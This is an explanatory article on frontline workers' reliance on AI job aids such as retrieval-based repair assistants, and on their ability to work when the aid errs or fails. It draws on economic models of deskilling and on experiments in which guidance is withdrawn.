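# Frontline workers' reliance on AI job aids and their ability to work without them

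## What AI job aids are and what workers fall back on without them

An AI job aid is software that advises a worker during a task, using an AI model to generate or select advice for the case at hand. Its frontline users serve customers or patients, or make, move or repair things, on the spot and often under time pressure. They include call-centre agents, technicians, shop staff, drivers and clinicians. An aid can help them a good deal, but when its advice is wrong or the service is down, it matters how much they can still do alone.

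In an invented but ordinary case, a technician at an equipment-rental yard has an excavator whose boom lifts slowly. She types the symptom and the fault code into an assistant like the one that the vendor Elevat (2026) launched in February, which turns fault codes, service manuals and repair history into an ordered list of steps. The fourth of its six steps is to set the main relief valve, which caps the hydraulic pressure, to 240 bar. That figure is right for a later version of the excavator, but this one should be set to 210. She sets the valve to 240, the boom lifts quickly, and the machine goes back out to a customer with its hoses under more pressure than the maker allows.

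The next morning a second excavator comes in with the same slow boom, and the assistant will not load. Now she has to know the order of the checks herself, or find a manual, or at least know whom to ring. (If she does find the manual, she may also find out about yesterday.)

### From the printed checklist to the generated answer

A job aid is anything a worker consults during a task to find out what to do, such as a checklist on a clipboard, a wiring diagram inside a cabinet door, or an app on a phone. Unlike training, which comes before the task, a job aid is available during it, so the worker doesn't have to remember everything.

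An electronic performance support system is software that delivers job aids while people work. The term first appeared in 1991, according to TechScribe's *Electronic Performance Support Systems (EPSSs)*, and the idea goes back to Gloria Gery. IGI Global's *What is EPSS (Electronic Performance Support Systems)* summarises her definition as an electronic system that gives integrated, on-demand access to information, tools and methods, so that people can perform at a high level "with a minimum amount of support from others". *Performance support tools* (McManus and Rossett, 2006) offers "job aids on steroids" as another name.

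Gery's early definition already aimed at a worker who rarely has to ask a colleague, and knowledgeable colleagues are one of the things people fall back on when software fails. Early writers also hoped the systems would help people learn, so the history includes more than the worry that an aid might leave people less able. *Working and learning with electronic performance support systems*, a study of whether the systems worked, treated them as a way to bring training into the job itself.

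Through all of this, the content stayed fixed. One person wrote the procedure, another checked it, the company issued it, and every technician read the same page. Even augmented reality aids, which use a headset or projector to lay work instructions over the worker's view of the machine, follow this pattern. In *Toward a Full-Stack Framework for Industrial Augmented Reality*, Chinichian and Palm (2026) advise manufacturers to decide who writes and maintains the content, who certifies it and who responds to incidents before they choose a device. Certification makes sense for these instructions because their content is fixed.

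The assistant generates an answer only when the technician asks for it. Her employer can check the manuals that feed the assistant, test it on sample questions and filter its output, but nobody can approve in advance the exact six steps that appear on her screen. She is probably the only person who reads them before the valve is turned. A misprint in a manual misleads every reader until someone reports it and the publisher corrects it, whereas a bad generated step may reach one technician once and may not reappear when her supervisor enters the same question to see what went wrong.

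A printed manual is not always the safer aid. Manuals contain mistakes too, and an approved page doesn't help a technician who can't find it in time. Some AI job aids only select among approved texts, so someone has checked the wording but not whether it fits the case. But workers who use AI job aids do take on some of the checking that used to happen before an aid was issued, and they may not be in a good position to do it. *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026) argues that fluent, judgment-like AI output "invites deference in ways fixed-output tools do not". The paper is theoretical and about medical training, so its claim is a hypothesis about other frontline work, though a plausible one.

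### How an assistant arrives at a wrong step

Most company assistants of this kind do not rely on what a language model happened to absorb in training. They look things up first, a design that engineers call retrieval-augmented generation. United Rentals (2025), the world's largest equipment-rental company, uses a tool named Manual Assist AI, which locates the correct manual among thousands, summarises the service procedure and points to the most relevant pages. AI CERTs outlines the machinery behind it, and the general sequence runs like this:

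1. Before anyone asks anything, software splits the manuals into passages and computes an "embedding" for each one: a list of numbers that puts passages with similar meanings close together.
2. When a question arrives, the software computes an embedding for it in the same way and picks out the nearest passages.
3. The software hands the question and those passages to a language model, with an instruction to answer from them.
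4. The model writes the answer, piece by piece, as a likely continuation of what it has in front of it.

Step 2 measures how closely a passage resembles the question, not whether it is true of the machine in the yard, and most errors start there. The search may return the wrong document, such as a manual for a crane whose boom also lifts slowly. It may also return the right kind of document for the wrong model. The manuals for two versions of one excavator probably share nearly all their wording, so the passage with 240 in it matches the technician's question about as well as the passage with 210.

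The matching problem is a big one in practice. Ascendum, a Portuguese company described in McKinsey's *Adding a powerful new tool to the field mechanic's toolbelt*, maintains more than 25 brands of machinery and equipment. Rapid Automation's *Field Service AI Assistant Gives Equipment Technicians Instant Answers in Any Language*, a vendor's account of a project for an equipment manufacturer, reports that technicians on site often lacked the exact unit's history, the parts that fit its model and revision, and the procedure for its configuration. Designers can narrow the search by model and serial number, which helps as long as the technician enters the number correctly and the documents are labelled correctly.

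If the manufacturer has replaced a procedure but the old version is still in the index, the search may return either one unless a designer has added a rule to favor the newer version. Splitting a manual into passages can also separate a step from the warning printed just above it.

Finally, when the passages leave a gap, the model may fill it with an invented step that sounds like it came from a service manual. This is the clearest example of a hallucinated instruction, a plausible step or fact that an AI model produces but that is false or unsupported by its sources.

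AI CERTs says that summaries drawn from retrieved passages reduce the risk of hallucination. That is reasonable for invented content, but retrieval does little to prevent other errors. An assistant that accurately summarises the wrong manual gives a wrong answer with a link to a real page. A technician who opens the source page could catch an invented step, but not the wrong figure of 240, because the page does list 240. To catch that error, she would have to compare the front of the manual with the plate on the machine.

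### Who uses these aids now

Lowe's, the American home-improvement chain, provides its staff with an assistant called Mylow Companion. It is available to roughly 300,000 associates in 1,700 stores, and nearly half of the interactions happen by voice, according to OpenAI (2026), whose models run it. Emerj reports that it draws on the company's own product catalogue, inventory data and project guidance. It is less clear how much the staff use it. In August, Lowe's chief executive cited more than 25 million questions since the 2025 launch, but the total quoted by Digital Commerce 360 (2026) combines questions from customers and associates. OpenAI adds that internal usage patterns suggest newer associates use the tool frequently while experienced ones use it for questions outside their usual departments, which would mean that the workers who rely on it most have the least experience to fall back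 on.

At United Rentals, a company of about 27,900 employees, the field service tool Manual Assist AI had more than 4,000 monthly users by December 2025. The company says the tool speeds up repairs but does not say by how much.

At Penda Health in Kenya, the clinician does the work and the software reviews it, which is nearly the reverse of the technician's position. Clinical officers, who see patients on their own much as nurse practitioners do, type their notes into a computer while a tool called AI Consult checks them. Michigan Public (2026) describes a trial covering nearly 10,000 patient encounters at 16 clinics, and an officer who credits the tool with helping to catch an infant's possible heart defect.

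The best-documented case in contact centres comes from a 2023 study by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond of 5,179 customer-support agents, which Crowston and Bolici (2025) summarise in *Deskilling and upskilling with AI systems*. The agents' AI assistant monitored their chats with customers and suggested documents that might solve the problem.

Some use of AI job aids never appears in an employer's figures. *Meet a 70-year-old Home Depot store associate who uses AI* (O'Brien and Sanders, 2026) profiles Gene Walinski, who works in the electrical department of a Florida store and consults an AI assistant on his own phone about once an hour. Home Depot neither asked him to nor stopped him. "I think my job would suffer if I couldn't," he said. An employer planning for an outage could easily overlook this kind of dependence because it doesn't provide the tool.

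Kemp's *Frequent Use of AI in the Workplace Continued to Rise in Q4* reports Gallup survey figures for American employees at the end of 2025. Among people whose jobs cannot be done remotely, which include most frontline jobs, 32% used AI at work at least a few times a year and 7% used it daily. For jobs that could be done remotely, the shares were 66% and 19%. In retail, 33% of employees used AI at least a few times a year and 10% used it daily. Use has grown since, and Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that 16% of all employees used AI daily by August 2026. Daily use was between 8% and 17% in every industry except technology, finance and professional services.

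None of these questions is specifically about job aids. A nurse who drafts an email with a chatbot counts as a user, while a technician who doesn't know that the manual search runs on AI may not. *The Future Of Work On The Frontlines* (Ascott, 2025) reports a survey of 1,500 frontline workers in the United States, Britain and Australia. In it, 48% said their workplace used AI, 25% said they interacted with it themselves, and 15% said anyone had consulted them before the tools were introduced. Some surveys also define "frontline" differently. In BCG's *AI at Work* (2026), it means white-collar staff who manage nobody. This evidence suggests that only a minority of actual frontline workers use AI regularly so far, though that may change because some individual employers are providing job aids to hundreds of thousands of people.

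### Fallback competence and its three parts

Fallback competence is the ability to do the task without the aid, to notice when the aid's instructions are wrong, and to keep work going when the aid fails. A worker can have any one of these abilities without the others.

Unaided performance is how well a person does the task without the aid. Even if the technician had twenty years of experience and could set a relief valve from memory, she might still have set it to 240. To catch the mistake, she would have to stop and compare the figure with what she knows. Automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of checking for oneself, makes that less likely. A commission error is doing something wrong by following an aid's wrong instruction, and an omission error is missing a problem because the aid did not flag it, as when a clinician misses a heart murmur because the checking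 software raised no alert.

A worker who cannot do a task alone may still catch an aid's error. A trainee who could not diagnose a slow boom alone, but who always compares the manual's cover with the plate on the machine, would have caught the wrong figure. Catching errors depends on habit and access to the source as well as skill at the task. An employer can measure it with seeded errors, which are known mistakes that a tester places in the aid's output or in the worker's task. A good score is weak evidence of how well the same person can work without the aid.

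Whether workers can keep going without an AI job aid depends partly on their workplace. An outage is a period in which the aid, or a system it depends on, is unavailable, and a downtime procedure is the agreed way of working until it returns. An expert may be stuck if work orders and parts stock records are on the same network that failed. A novice may manage well enough in a branch that keeps printed manuals and has a rule to tag the machine, send the customer another one and call the senior mechanic. A Lowe's executive told OpenAI that when the plumbing expert was away, three people used to spend half an hour trying to help with replacing an outdoor tap, and that one associate can now do it in minutes. The old way is slow, but staff can fall back on it during an outage, and a store that cut its staff to match the faster time would be less able to do so.

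Deskilling here means the loss of a skill the worker once had, though Crowston and Bolici also use the word for jobs that come to need less skill, which can happen without any individual getting worse at anything. They cite a company whose accountants, after years of relying on highly automated software, could no longer carry out one of their own processes without it. The problem surfaced when a less automated system replaced the software. Never-skilling is the failure to acquire a skill because the aid was there from the start. Walinski, who came to the electrical aisle last year from a career in the car business, would be an example if he still needed the phone for the same questions five years on. Tsim and colleagues add "mis-skilling", in which a learner picks up a flawed skill that seems sound.

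Employers can detect deskilling by testing the same workers before and after an aid arrives. They can detect never-skilling only by comparing workers who learned the job with the aid to those who learned without it, because the first group had no skill to lose. Practice can refresh a lost skill, but workers who never had the skill need to be taught it.

Failures of the aid also differ in how easily workers can notice them. In an outage, the screen is blank, everyone in the branch knows within minutes, and staff can begin a downtime procedure if there is one. A silent wrong answer looks exactly like a right one, so it triggers no procedure, and the only safeguard at that moment is the person reading it. Some failures fall in between. If an assistant's document search breaks while its language model keeps running, it may go on giving fluent answers that aren't based on the manual. A checker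 that works in the background can stop without anyone noticing, because it also shows nothing when it finds no problems. A clinician who sees no alert cannot tell whether the note is sound or the checker has lost its connection, unless the screen shows that the checker is running.

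## Why a job aid might weaken or strengthen skill

If the rental-yard technician asks her assistant about every slow boom for a year, she could end up knowing more or less about them than when she started. She will have read more diagnoses than most mechanics ever do, but she may not have made one herself. Psychologists have described mechanisms that can strengthen or weaken skill in this situation, most of them long before language models existed. These mechanisms affect different people, and an employer would notice them in different ways.

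### How an aid can weaken skill

People get worse at things they stop doing. Tsim and colleagues describe this disuse as cumulative, with the skill eroding even when each decision to hand a step to the AI is sensible. Disuse should affect only the steps the aid has taken over. The technician still fits gauges and turns valves every day, so she should stay good at both, but her sense of what to check first should fade.

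Newcomers have no skill to lose through disuse, but they can miss out on retrieval practice. Pulling a procedure out of memory makes it easier to recall next time, and usually does more for long-term memory than reading the procedure again. If the aid shows the answer before the worker has tried to remember it, she never makes the attempt. A technician could follow the same six steps forty times, reading carefully each time, and still be unable to list them when the screen is blank. (She shouldn't memorise everything. A relief-valve pressure is a thing to look up every time. What she needs in her head is the order of the checks, and the fact that the pressure differs between versions.)

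The guidance hypothesis comes from research on how people learn movements. Salmoni, Schmidt and Walter set it out in a 1984 review of studies in which people practised a movement while experimenters told them how far off they were. Constant feedback steers learners to the right movement during practice, but they come to depend on it and pay less attention to signs, such as how the movement feels, that would reveal an error when nobody is giving feedback. The hypothesis therefore predicts that people with constant guidance do better while they have it, but worse than people who had less of it once both groups work alone. If that holds for job aids, an employer who measures output only while the aid is running could conclude that it strengthens skill when it actually weakens it. But diagnosing a hydraulic fault is not much like moving an arm to a target, so experiments are needed to show how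 far the hypothesis applies to job aids.

Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation* examines the work left to people once a machine handles the ordinary cases. Bainbridge, a psychologist, was writing about process plants and aircraft. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, including taking over when something goes wrong. The plant is probably behaving strangely at that moment, so the operator needs more skill than ordinary running requires. But operators used to get their practice from ordinary running, which is now automated, so a formerly experienced operator may have become an inexperienced one. Bainbridge added that operators of the first automated plants had learned the job by hand, and that later generations would not have that experience to draw on. The first operators therefore risk losing their skill (deskilling), and later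 ones risk never acquiring it (never-skilling).

The technician is better off than Bainbridge's operators in that she still does the repair herself. But the cases her assistant can't handle are likely to be unusual, such as a modified machine or a fault with two causes, and she may meet them without ever having worked through easy cases alone. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training. If the same is true of job aids, an employer who buys one to spend less on training may not be able to.

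### How an aid can build skill

A worked example is a problem shown with its solution, step by step. Novices often learn more by studying several of these than by struggling through the same problems, because they don't yet know what to look for and spend most of their effort searching. A good answer from an assistant is a worked example about the machine in front of the worker, but it has to include the reasons. A mechanic who is told only to set the valve to 210 bar learns a number, while an explanation of why low relief pressure slows a boom might also help her with the next machine. The benefit shrinks as people gain skill, since an experienced mechanic learns little from steps she already knows.

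An aid can also expose workers to experts' methods. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond suggested that the AI in their customer-support study spread the practices of the more proficient agents to the rest. Crowston and Bolici read the same result as deskilling, by which they mean that the job needs less skill. Both readings could be right, and as Crowston and Bolici say, it is an open question whether non-experts who use such a system learn to do the task independently. They cite one system that did improve novices' skills, which was built around the way experts organise their knowledge and included explanations.

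Finally, an aid can give feedback on more cases than any supervisor has time for. Crowston and Bolici describe software that analysed the calls of 429 sales agents and advised them on how to improve. Middle-ranked agents gained the most. The lowest-ranked agents couldn't absorb so much advice, but they improved too once the software gave them less.

The history of calculators gives good reason to doubt that taking work off people always makes them worse at it. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites meta-analyses of 79 and 54 classroom studies in which calculators improved students' operational and problem-solving skills. But those students also had teachers and lessons, so the result may not apply to a technician who uses an AI assistant while working through a queue of machines.

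### Conditions that decide the outcome

Whether the worker makes her own attempt before consulting the aid probably matters most. Attempting first restores the retrieval practice and gives her an answer to compare with the aid's. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) reports that programmers and students who delegated whole tasks lost conceptual understanding, while some other ways of working with AI preserved learning. The technician might spend a minute naming the most likely cause before she opens the app.

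She also has to see how the repair turned out. If a machine goes out to a customer and fails three weeks later on a building site, she may never hear about it. The results she does see can mislead her. When she set the relief valve to 240 bar, the boom lifted quickly, so the one result she saw made a wrong instruction look right.

How much a worker can learn from a job aid depends on how often she repeats the task. She has many chances to learn a repair if the fault comes in every week, but few if it comes in every two years, however well the assistant explains it. For rare faults, the employer has to choose between separate training and a good manual.

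A worker's prior skill affects both the benefits and the risks of using a job aid. Novices can gain the most from examples but are the least able to recognize a bad one. Experienced workers can judge the advice, but they could lose skills they already have.

All of this is still prediction. Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026) note in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* that existing studies mostly measure immediate performance and short-term retention, and do not establish a lasting decline after the AI help ends.

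### What practice costs the employer

Asking workers to try first takes time, and the employer pays for it. Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026), in *Managing the Human Fallback*, work out when a profit-seeking firm would do so. Their model has two periods, which could be this year and next, and four main quantities:

- Skill, *s*, is the share of a standard load of tasks that the worker completes correctly alone.
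- AI capability, *α*, is the share that the AI completes correctly when it is working.
- Failure probability, *π*, is the chance that the AI can't be used and the worker has to do the task alone.
- Engagement, *h*, runs from 0 to 1 and is how much of the work the firm routes through the worker, for instance by having her review more of it or do more of it by hand.

A further number, *δ*, sets how far a fully engaged worker pulls the result towards her own level. The expected share of tasks done correctly is then:

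(1 − π) × [α + δh(s − α)] + π × s

The first part covers the time when the AI works, and the second the time when it doesn't. If the worker is less skilled than the AI, *s* − *α* is negative, so any engagement lowers output today. In return it protects her skill, which next year will be:

s + (1 − π) × [h(φπ + γ) − γ] × (α − s)

Here *γ* is the rate at which skill erodes when the AI does the work, and *φ* is the rate at which an engaged worker learns.

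Suppose the AI completes 90% of jobs correctly, the worker alone completes 60%, and the AI is down 2% of the time. She has 1,000 jobs a year, so the AI is down for 20 of them. Let *δ* = 0.1, *φ* = 0.5 and *γ* = 0.3. Singh and colleagues use these values of *φ* and *γ* in some of their illustrations. None of the numbers in this example is a measurement.

| | No engagement | Full engagement |
|---|---|---|
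| Jobs done correctly this year, of 1,000 | 894 | 865 |
| Worker's skill next year | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Jobs done correctly next year while the AI is down, of 20 | 10.2 | 12.1 |

The firm gives up 29 jobs this year to gain about two next year. In the model it also has to pay a more skilled worker more, so on these figures it would leave the work to the AI. Even before counting wages, the AI would have to fail about 24% of the time for full engagement to break even. Engagement also hardly raises her skill and mostly keeps it from falling. Consistent with Bainbridge's argument, an AI this reliable gives her so little practice alone that the firm would have to keep her 97% engaged just to hold her skill steady.

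The 2% is an average, and the formula gives the same answer however the failures are spread. If they are spread evenly, they total about ten minutes a day. The technician can do her paperwork until the assistant comes back, so she loses almost nothing, and her fallback skill is worth even less than the table suggests. If the failures all come in one outage, it lasts a working week. That is too long to wait, and every technician in the branch needs help at once from the same two senior mechanics. Fallback skill is most valuable in a long outage like this, but technicians get no practice beforehand. A few minutes of failure every day might give them some.

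The formula also gives every job the same value, whether the work goes well or does harm. For full engagement to break even in this example, each extra job that her skill saves during a failure would have to be worth about 16 ordinary ones. That seems unlikely at the hardware store, where a customer might go home with the wrong cable. It is easy to believe when a hose could burst beside an operator or a clinic could miss an infant's heart defect. In those cases, the firm should keep its workers in practice even if the AI fails just as rarely.

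### Which workers get the practice

When engagement is profitable and workers can't move to a rival, the firm in the model engages its least skilled workers most. It sets a target skill level, high enough for a fallback, and engages each worker only as much as needed to reach it. A worker far below the target gets full engagement, and one who would stay above it even after a year of erosion gets none.

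Singh and colleagues give two reasons for this pattern. Weak workers have the widest gap to close, so the same engagement adds more skill, and they are cheaper to improve because pay rises more and more steeply with skill. The second reason matters more. In the paper's proof, the gap multiplies both the output lost today and the skill gained for tomorrow, so it cancels out of the decision whether to engage a worker at all. If pay rose in a straight line with skill, the firm would fully engage either every worker below the AI's level or none of them. The result is therefore less reliable for employers with flat pay bands, as many shops and call centres have.

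The pattern can reverse when workers are free to leave. Singh and colleagues consider two firms that pay the same market wages, so workers choose between them partly by how much skill each job will build. Each firm can then attract workers by involving them more in the work. Involving workers just below the AI's level barely lowers output, and these workers value it most because a small gain in skill raises their pay more. The firms may therefore give the most practice to their best workers and little to the beginners, who would be most helpless in an outage.

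That reversal happens only if workers respond strongly to the prospect of learning. A hydraulics technician might, but a shop assistant choosing between two stores probably decides on pay and commute. When workers respond only weakly, the model gives the result that the economist Gary Becker described in 1962, in which a firm trains less because workers may take the portable skills it pays for to another employer. In one of the paper's examples, two identical firms split, one engaging its workers fully and the other not at all, and the second earns more per worker (7.73 against 7.47) by drawing on skill that the first one built. The AI in that example fails 72% of the time in the first period and 48% in the second, far more often than any aid a company would keep.

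### Managers who move on and checkers who find nothing

The manager who decides how heavily to use an aid may leave before anyone notices the lost skill. *The Augmentation Trap* (Caosun and Aral, 2026) models this problem. In the model, a worker's skill settles at her full potential multiplied by the share of the work she does without AI, so someone who uses AI for half the work ends up at half her potential. Even a decision-maker who foresees this loss may choose the AI, because the extra output comes first and the loss later.

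In the augmentation trap, a worker ends up worse off over her whole working life, judged by her own preferences, than she would have been without the AI. In the model, a worker who sets her own level of AI use can't fall into the trap, because she could choose not to use it, but a manager who sets the level for her can put her there. In the paper's illustration, a manager with a three-year horizon sets AI use at 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1, while a worker planning a ten-year career would choose 0.14. Her skill settles at 0.75 of its potential under the manager's choice, instead of 0.86 under her own. If she went back to unaided work, she would need about 2.3 years to recover half of the loss.

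In the model, the skills of novices and experienced workers on the same team can also diverge. Where the AI mostly replaces skill, novices use it heavily, learn less, and so need it more, until in the extreme case they have no skill left. Their experienced colleagues rarely use it and keep improving. Caosun and Aral give customer-service scripting as one example of work where full automation leaves the worker worse off, and diagnostic AI for experienced doctors as one example where AI leaves the worker better off. These examples illustrate the categories and are not findings.

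*The Capability Transfer* (Catrinescu, 2026) extends the model to a firm with junior and senior staff. Juniors become seniors only by practising on tasks that the AI doesn't cover, and there are fewer of those every year. In the main scenario, the firm loses no output until 2032 and only 1.5% by 2035, when its capacity for work the AI doesn't cover has fallen by at least 41%. Those dates depend on assumed rates, so the more useful finding is that a firm may lose this capacity for years before its output figures show it.

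Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon find that the pay needed to keep people watching for AI errors rises sharply as the AI gets more reliable, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*. In a simplified example with invented numbers, checking an answer takes effort worth 10 cents to the worker, and the employer can pay a bonus only for jobs that turn out well. If the AI is wrong once in ten jobs, checking raises the worker's chance of a bonus from 90% to 100%, so the bonus has to be at least $1 to make checking worthwhile. If the AI is wrong once in a hundred jobs, checking raises that chance by only one percentage point, so the bonus has to be at least $10, and the employer pays it on nearly every job.

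A firm in that position might delay adopting the AI, or stop paying for checks and accept occasional failures. It might even prefer a less reliable AI. In an experiment that Crowston and Bolici describe, recruiters with a less accurate AI examined job applications more carefully and made better judgments than recruiters with a more accurate one. According to Knowledge at Wharton, an AI that is predictably weak at certain tasks also helps, because people know where to look for mistakes.

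Workers have more reason to check a job aid's answers if their employer can see the checking itself and not only its results. The employer could ask for a photo of the machine's plate, or plant errors for careful workers to find. A technician who will be standing next to the hose also has reasons to check besides pay, including her own safety.

### How far to trust the models

These models assume that job aids weaken skill, so they are not evidence that it happens. Caosun and Aral acknowledge that in their model AI use always reduces skill on balance, which rules out an aid that teaches. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026), another economic model, treats AI help and the worker's own effort as perfect substitutes. That assumption guarantees that more help means less effort and lower skill.

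In the main version of Singh and colleagues' model, workers learn only if the AI sometimes fails, so an assistant that never failed would teach them nothing, however good its worked examples. They also try other versions, including one in which workers learn just from exposure to a working AI. In the earlier example, that version raises next year's gain from about two jobs to about five, still far fewer than the 29 given up. The conclusion for a reliable aid and low-stakes work therefore doesn't depend much on how people learn.

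It depends more on how an engaged worker affects output today. In the formula, she can only lower a better AI's output towards her own level. This matches a meta-analysis of 106 studies, cited by Caosun and Aral, in which people and AI together made worse decisions on average than the better of the two alone. But an engaged worker can also catch the AI's mistakes, even on jobs she couldn't have done alone. The AI in the example gets 98 jobs wrong in a year while it is working. If her checks caught 30 of them, the checks would be worthwhile immediately, and she would also keep her fallback skill.

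In these models, each worker also has only her own skill to fall back on. Workers don't interact at all in Singh and colleagues' version, but a real branch can keep a shelf of manuals and two mechanics who stay in practice, which costs far less than keeping everyone in practice. How many such people a branch needs depends on how quickly skill fades, and the erosion rates in these papers are only illustrative. Singh and colleagues suggest that a firm could estimate its own rate by having workers do some tasks without the AI and repeating the test after a period of heavy AI use.

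## Experiments in which guidance is taken away

An employer who tests workers without their AI, as Singh and colleagues suggest, learns how well they work alone but not why. If the rental-yard technician scores lower than she did a year ago, the assistant may have weakened her skill, or she may have spent the year on easier machines. Researchers separate these explanations by randomly assigning people to practise a task with or without an aid, then giving everyone the same test without it. Because the groups were assigned at random, a difference in scores too large to be luck should come from the aid.

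The meaning of the difference depends on what the comparison group had instead of the aid, since an aid may teach more than a video but less than a patient colleague. It also depends on when the test takes place, because people who do equally well right after practice can do very differently the next day.

### Assembly, welding and finding the way

The American armed forces were testing job performance aids, most of them illustrated step-by-step maintenance instructions, decades before chat assistants existed. Those studies mostly tested whether a recruit with a good aid could do repairs that otherwise required an experienced technician. Because the recruits kept the aid throughout, the studies do not show what they could have done without it. Comparisons of training with performance support have the same limitation when the supported group keeps its software for the final test.

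*Augmenting Learning with Augmented Reality* (Yoo, Reza and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which 20 engineering students assembled part of a marine engine three times on separate days, half with an augmented reality headset and half with paper instructions. The headset cut errors by between 31% and 84%, and most participants said they no longer needed it after two or three rounds. But in the last session the two groups swapped instructions instead of working without any, so the experiment didn't test whether they could do the job unaided.

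Markus Funk and colleagues did remove the aid, on an assembly line where a projector displayed each step in front of people building engine starters. Kosch, Funk and colleagues (2017), in *One Size does not Fit All*, summarise the results. New workers were slow while the projections were on. Once the researchers removed them, the same workers were faster and made fewer errors. Experienced workers found the projections distracting from the start. The summary contains no figures and mentions no group that learned another way, so the newcomers may have improved through practice alone. They had at least not become dependent on the projector. (Workers with cognitive impairments did best when the projections stayed on, so learning to do without an aid isn't a sensible goal for everyone.)

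In *Augmented Reality Training for Industrial Assembly Work*, Büttner, Prilla and Röcker (2020) compared a human trainer, projected instructions and a paper manual for teaching people to build a pneumatic model with 24 parts in 23 steps. Learners could reduce the projected instructions as they improved, until the system showed only error messages. All three groups trained until they could build the model from memory, which took about 40 minutes with each method.

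A test at that point would probably have found no difference between the groups. The next day, the participants rebuilt the model from memory. Those who had learned from a trainer made 0.9 errors on average, compared with 4.4 for those who had used projections and 5.6 for those who had used the manual. With only 24 people in the analysis, the difference between the projection and manual groups could be due to chance, but the trainer's advantage is clear.

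A week after the first session, the trainer group's advantage had gone, and all three groups averaged between 2.0 and 2.8 errors. Büttner and colleagues conclude that the method of training no longer matters once people have fully learned a task. But differences in the amount of practice could also explain the result. On the second day, anyone who made an error trained again until the model came out right. Most of the trainer group had nothing to correct, so the group averaged two minutes of extra training, compared with six for the projection group and ten for the manual group. The weaker groups caught up by practising more, while the trainer group slipped a little. For employers, the result is still encouraging, because it suggests that a few minutes of unaided practice the next day can make up for a weaker first lesson.

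Two people with the manual learned the model wrongly and were sure they had it right. Büttner and colleagues left them out of the averages, which flatters the manual. The projection group had some protection against this because an error message appeared as soon as they went wrong. (A human assistant was watching and triggered the messages, since the hand-tracking software wasn't reliable enough.)

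Welding depends more on movement than on remembering an order of steps. For *WeldAR*, Xu, Purnamasari and colleagues (2026) built a headset into a welding helmet to show learners, as they welded, whether the torch's distance, angles and speed were right. An indicator turned red when any of these went out of range. Twenty-four beginners practiced with the headset and with instructional videos, half starting with each. After each round of practice, they made six welds without guidance.

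The first of those tests gives the fairest comparison, because each group had tried only one method by then. The beginners who had trained with the headset stayed closer to the targets, mainly in speed and in one of the two torch angles. They were no better at keeping the right distance, perhaps because the headset made it hard to see the metal clearly. They then did about as well in their second test, after a round of video training. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that the skill had lasted, but the evidence is limited because the beginners had practised again between the tests and the whole session took only about 90 minutes.

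This result may not contradict the guidance hypothesis, even though the hypothesis predicts that people who practise with constant feedback come to depend on it. The hypothesis compares constant feedback with occasional feedback, and the video group had none while welding. The headset users were also making real welds, so they had other signals to learn from. Twenty participants mentioned the sound of the arc as a cue. Six said the overlays became a distraction once they were paying attention to the sound, the vibration and the metal.

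Few researchers measure how long a skill like this lasts, because they would have to bring participants back. Sun, Zhu and Howard (2026), in *Training Humans to Teach Robots*, brought back all 20 of their novices after two months. The novices were learning to pick up objects in a way that a robot could copy. Half of them had a headset that showed the path to follow, where to grip and how fast to move. The other half made the same 90 practice demonstrations without these cues. Then everyone recorded new demonstrations without cues. The researchers trained a robot on each person's recordings and counted how often it succeeded.

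With a cube that neither group had used in the practice rounds, the robots that had learned from the guided group succeeded 91% of the time, compared with 25% for those that had learned from the other group. Two months later, with no refresher and five kinds of fruit to pick up, the success rates were 85% and 46%. This is the best evidence here that people can keep a skill they learned with overlaid guidance after the guidance is removed, though it comes from ten people per group and an unusual task.

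With the shape the unguided group practised on, their robots succeeded 17% of the time before practice and 15% after it. Their demonstrations did get the object picked up, so they had no sign that anything was wrong. The technician's fast-lifting boom misled her in the same way. The headset gave the other group information they couldn't have got from practice alone.

In 2008, Toru Ishikawa and colleagues had people walk a set of routes. Those who followed a satellite navigation device drew poorer sketch maps afterwards than those whom a guide had first shown the way. The device users had failed to learn those particular routes, which is a small case of never-skilling. A delivery driver who has followed a phone's directions around a new district for a month may have the same trouble if the phone stops working. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* reports a broader view from Tapani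 Rinta-Kahila, an information-systems researcher, that satellite navigation has eroded people's navigation skills. Short experiments like Ishikawa's can't show whether years of following directions weaken a skill that people already had.

### Chat assistants

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with 1,222 American adults recruited online. In the first, participants solved 15 fraction problems. About half had a GPT-5 chat assistant in a sidebar for the first 12. The researchers had given the assistant the solution to each problem, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the result. The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone did the last three problems alone. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on how many they got right.

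The second experiment repeated the first with some corrections, and the third used reading-comprehension practice questions for the SAT, an American college-entrance test. The assistant helped in all three while it was available. The table shows the shares of the final problems that each group solved and skipped after the assistant was removed.

| | People in the analysis | Solved, after using AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, never had AI |
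|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 305 | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Fractions, second experiment | 585 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

The first row shows the largest gap but is the least reliable. Liu and colleagues wanted to exclude people who couldn't do basic fractions, so they dropped anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. But participants with the assistant could reach three by copying its answers. The rule removed 6 of the 191 people in the AI group and 43 of the 163 in the control group, so weak participants mostly stayed in the AI group but were dropped from the control group.

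Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated the gap. By a rough calculation, if everyone they dropped had stayed in and solved none of the last three problems, the solve rate would be about 0.55 in both groups. That assumption is extreme, since some of these people would have solved something and some were dropped only for failing an attention check. Even so, the first experiment can't show how large the harm is, or even that there was any.

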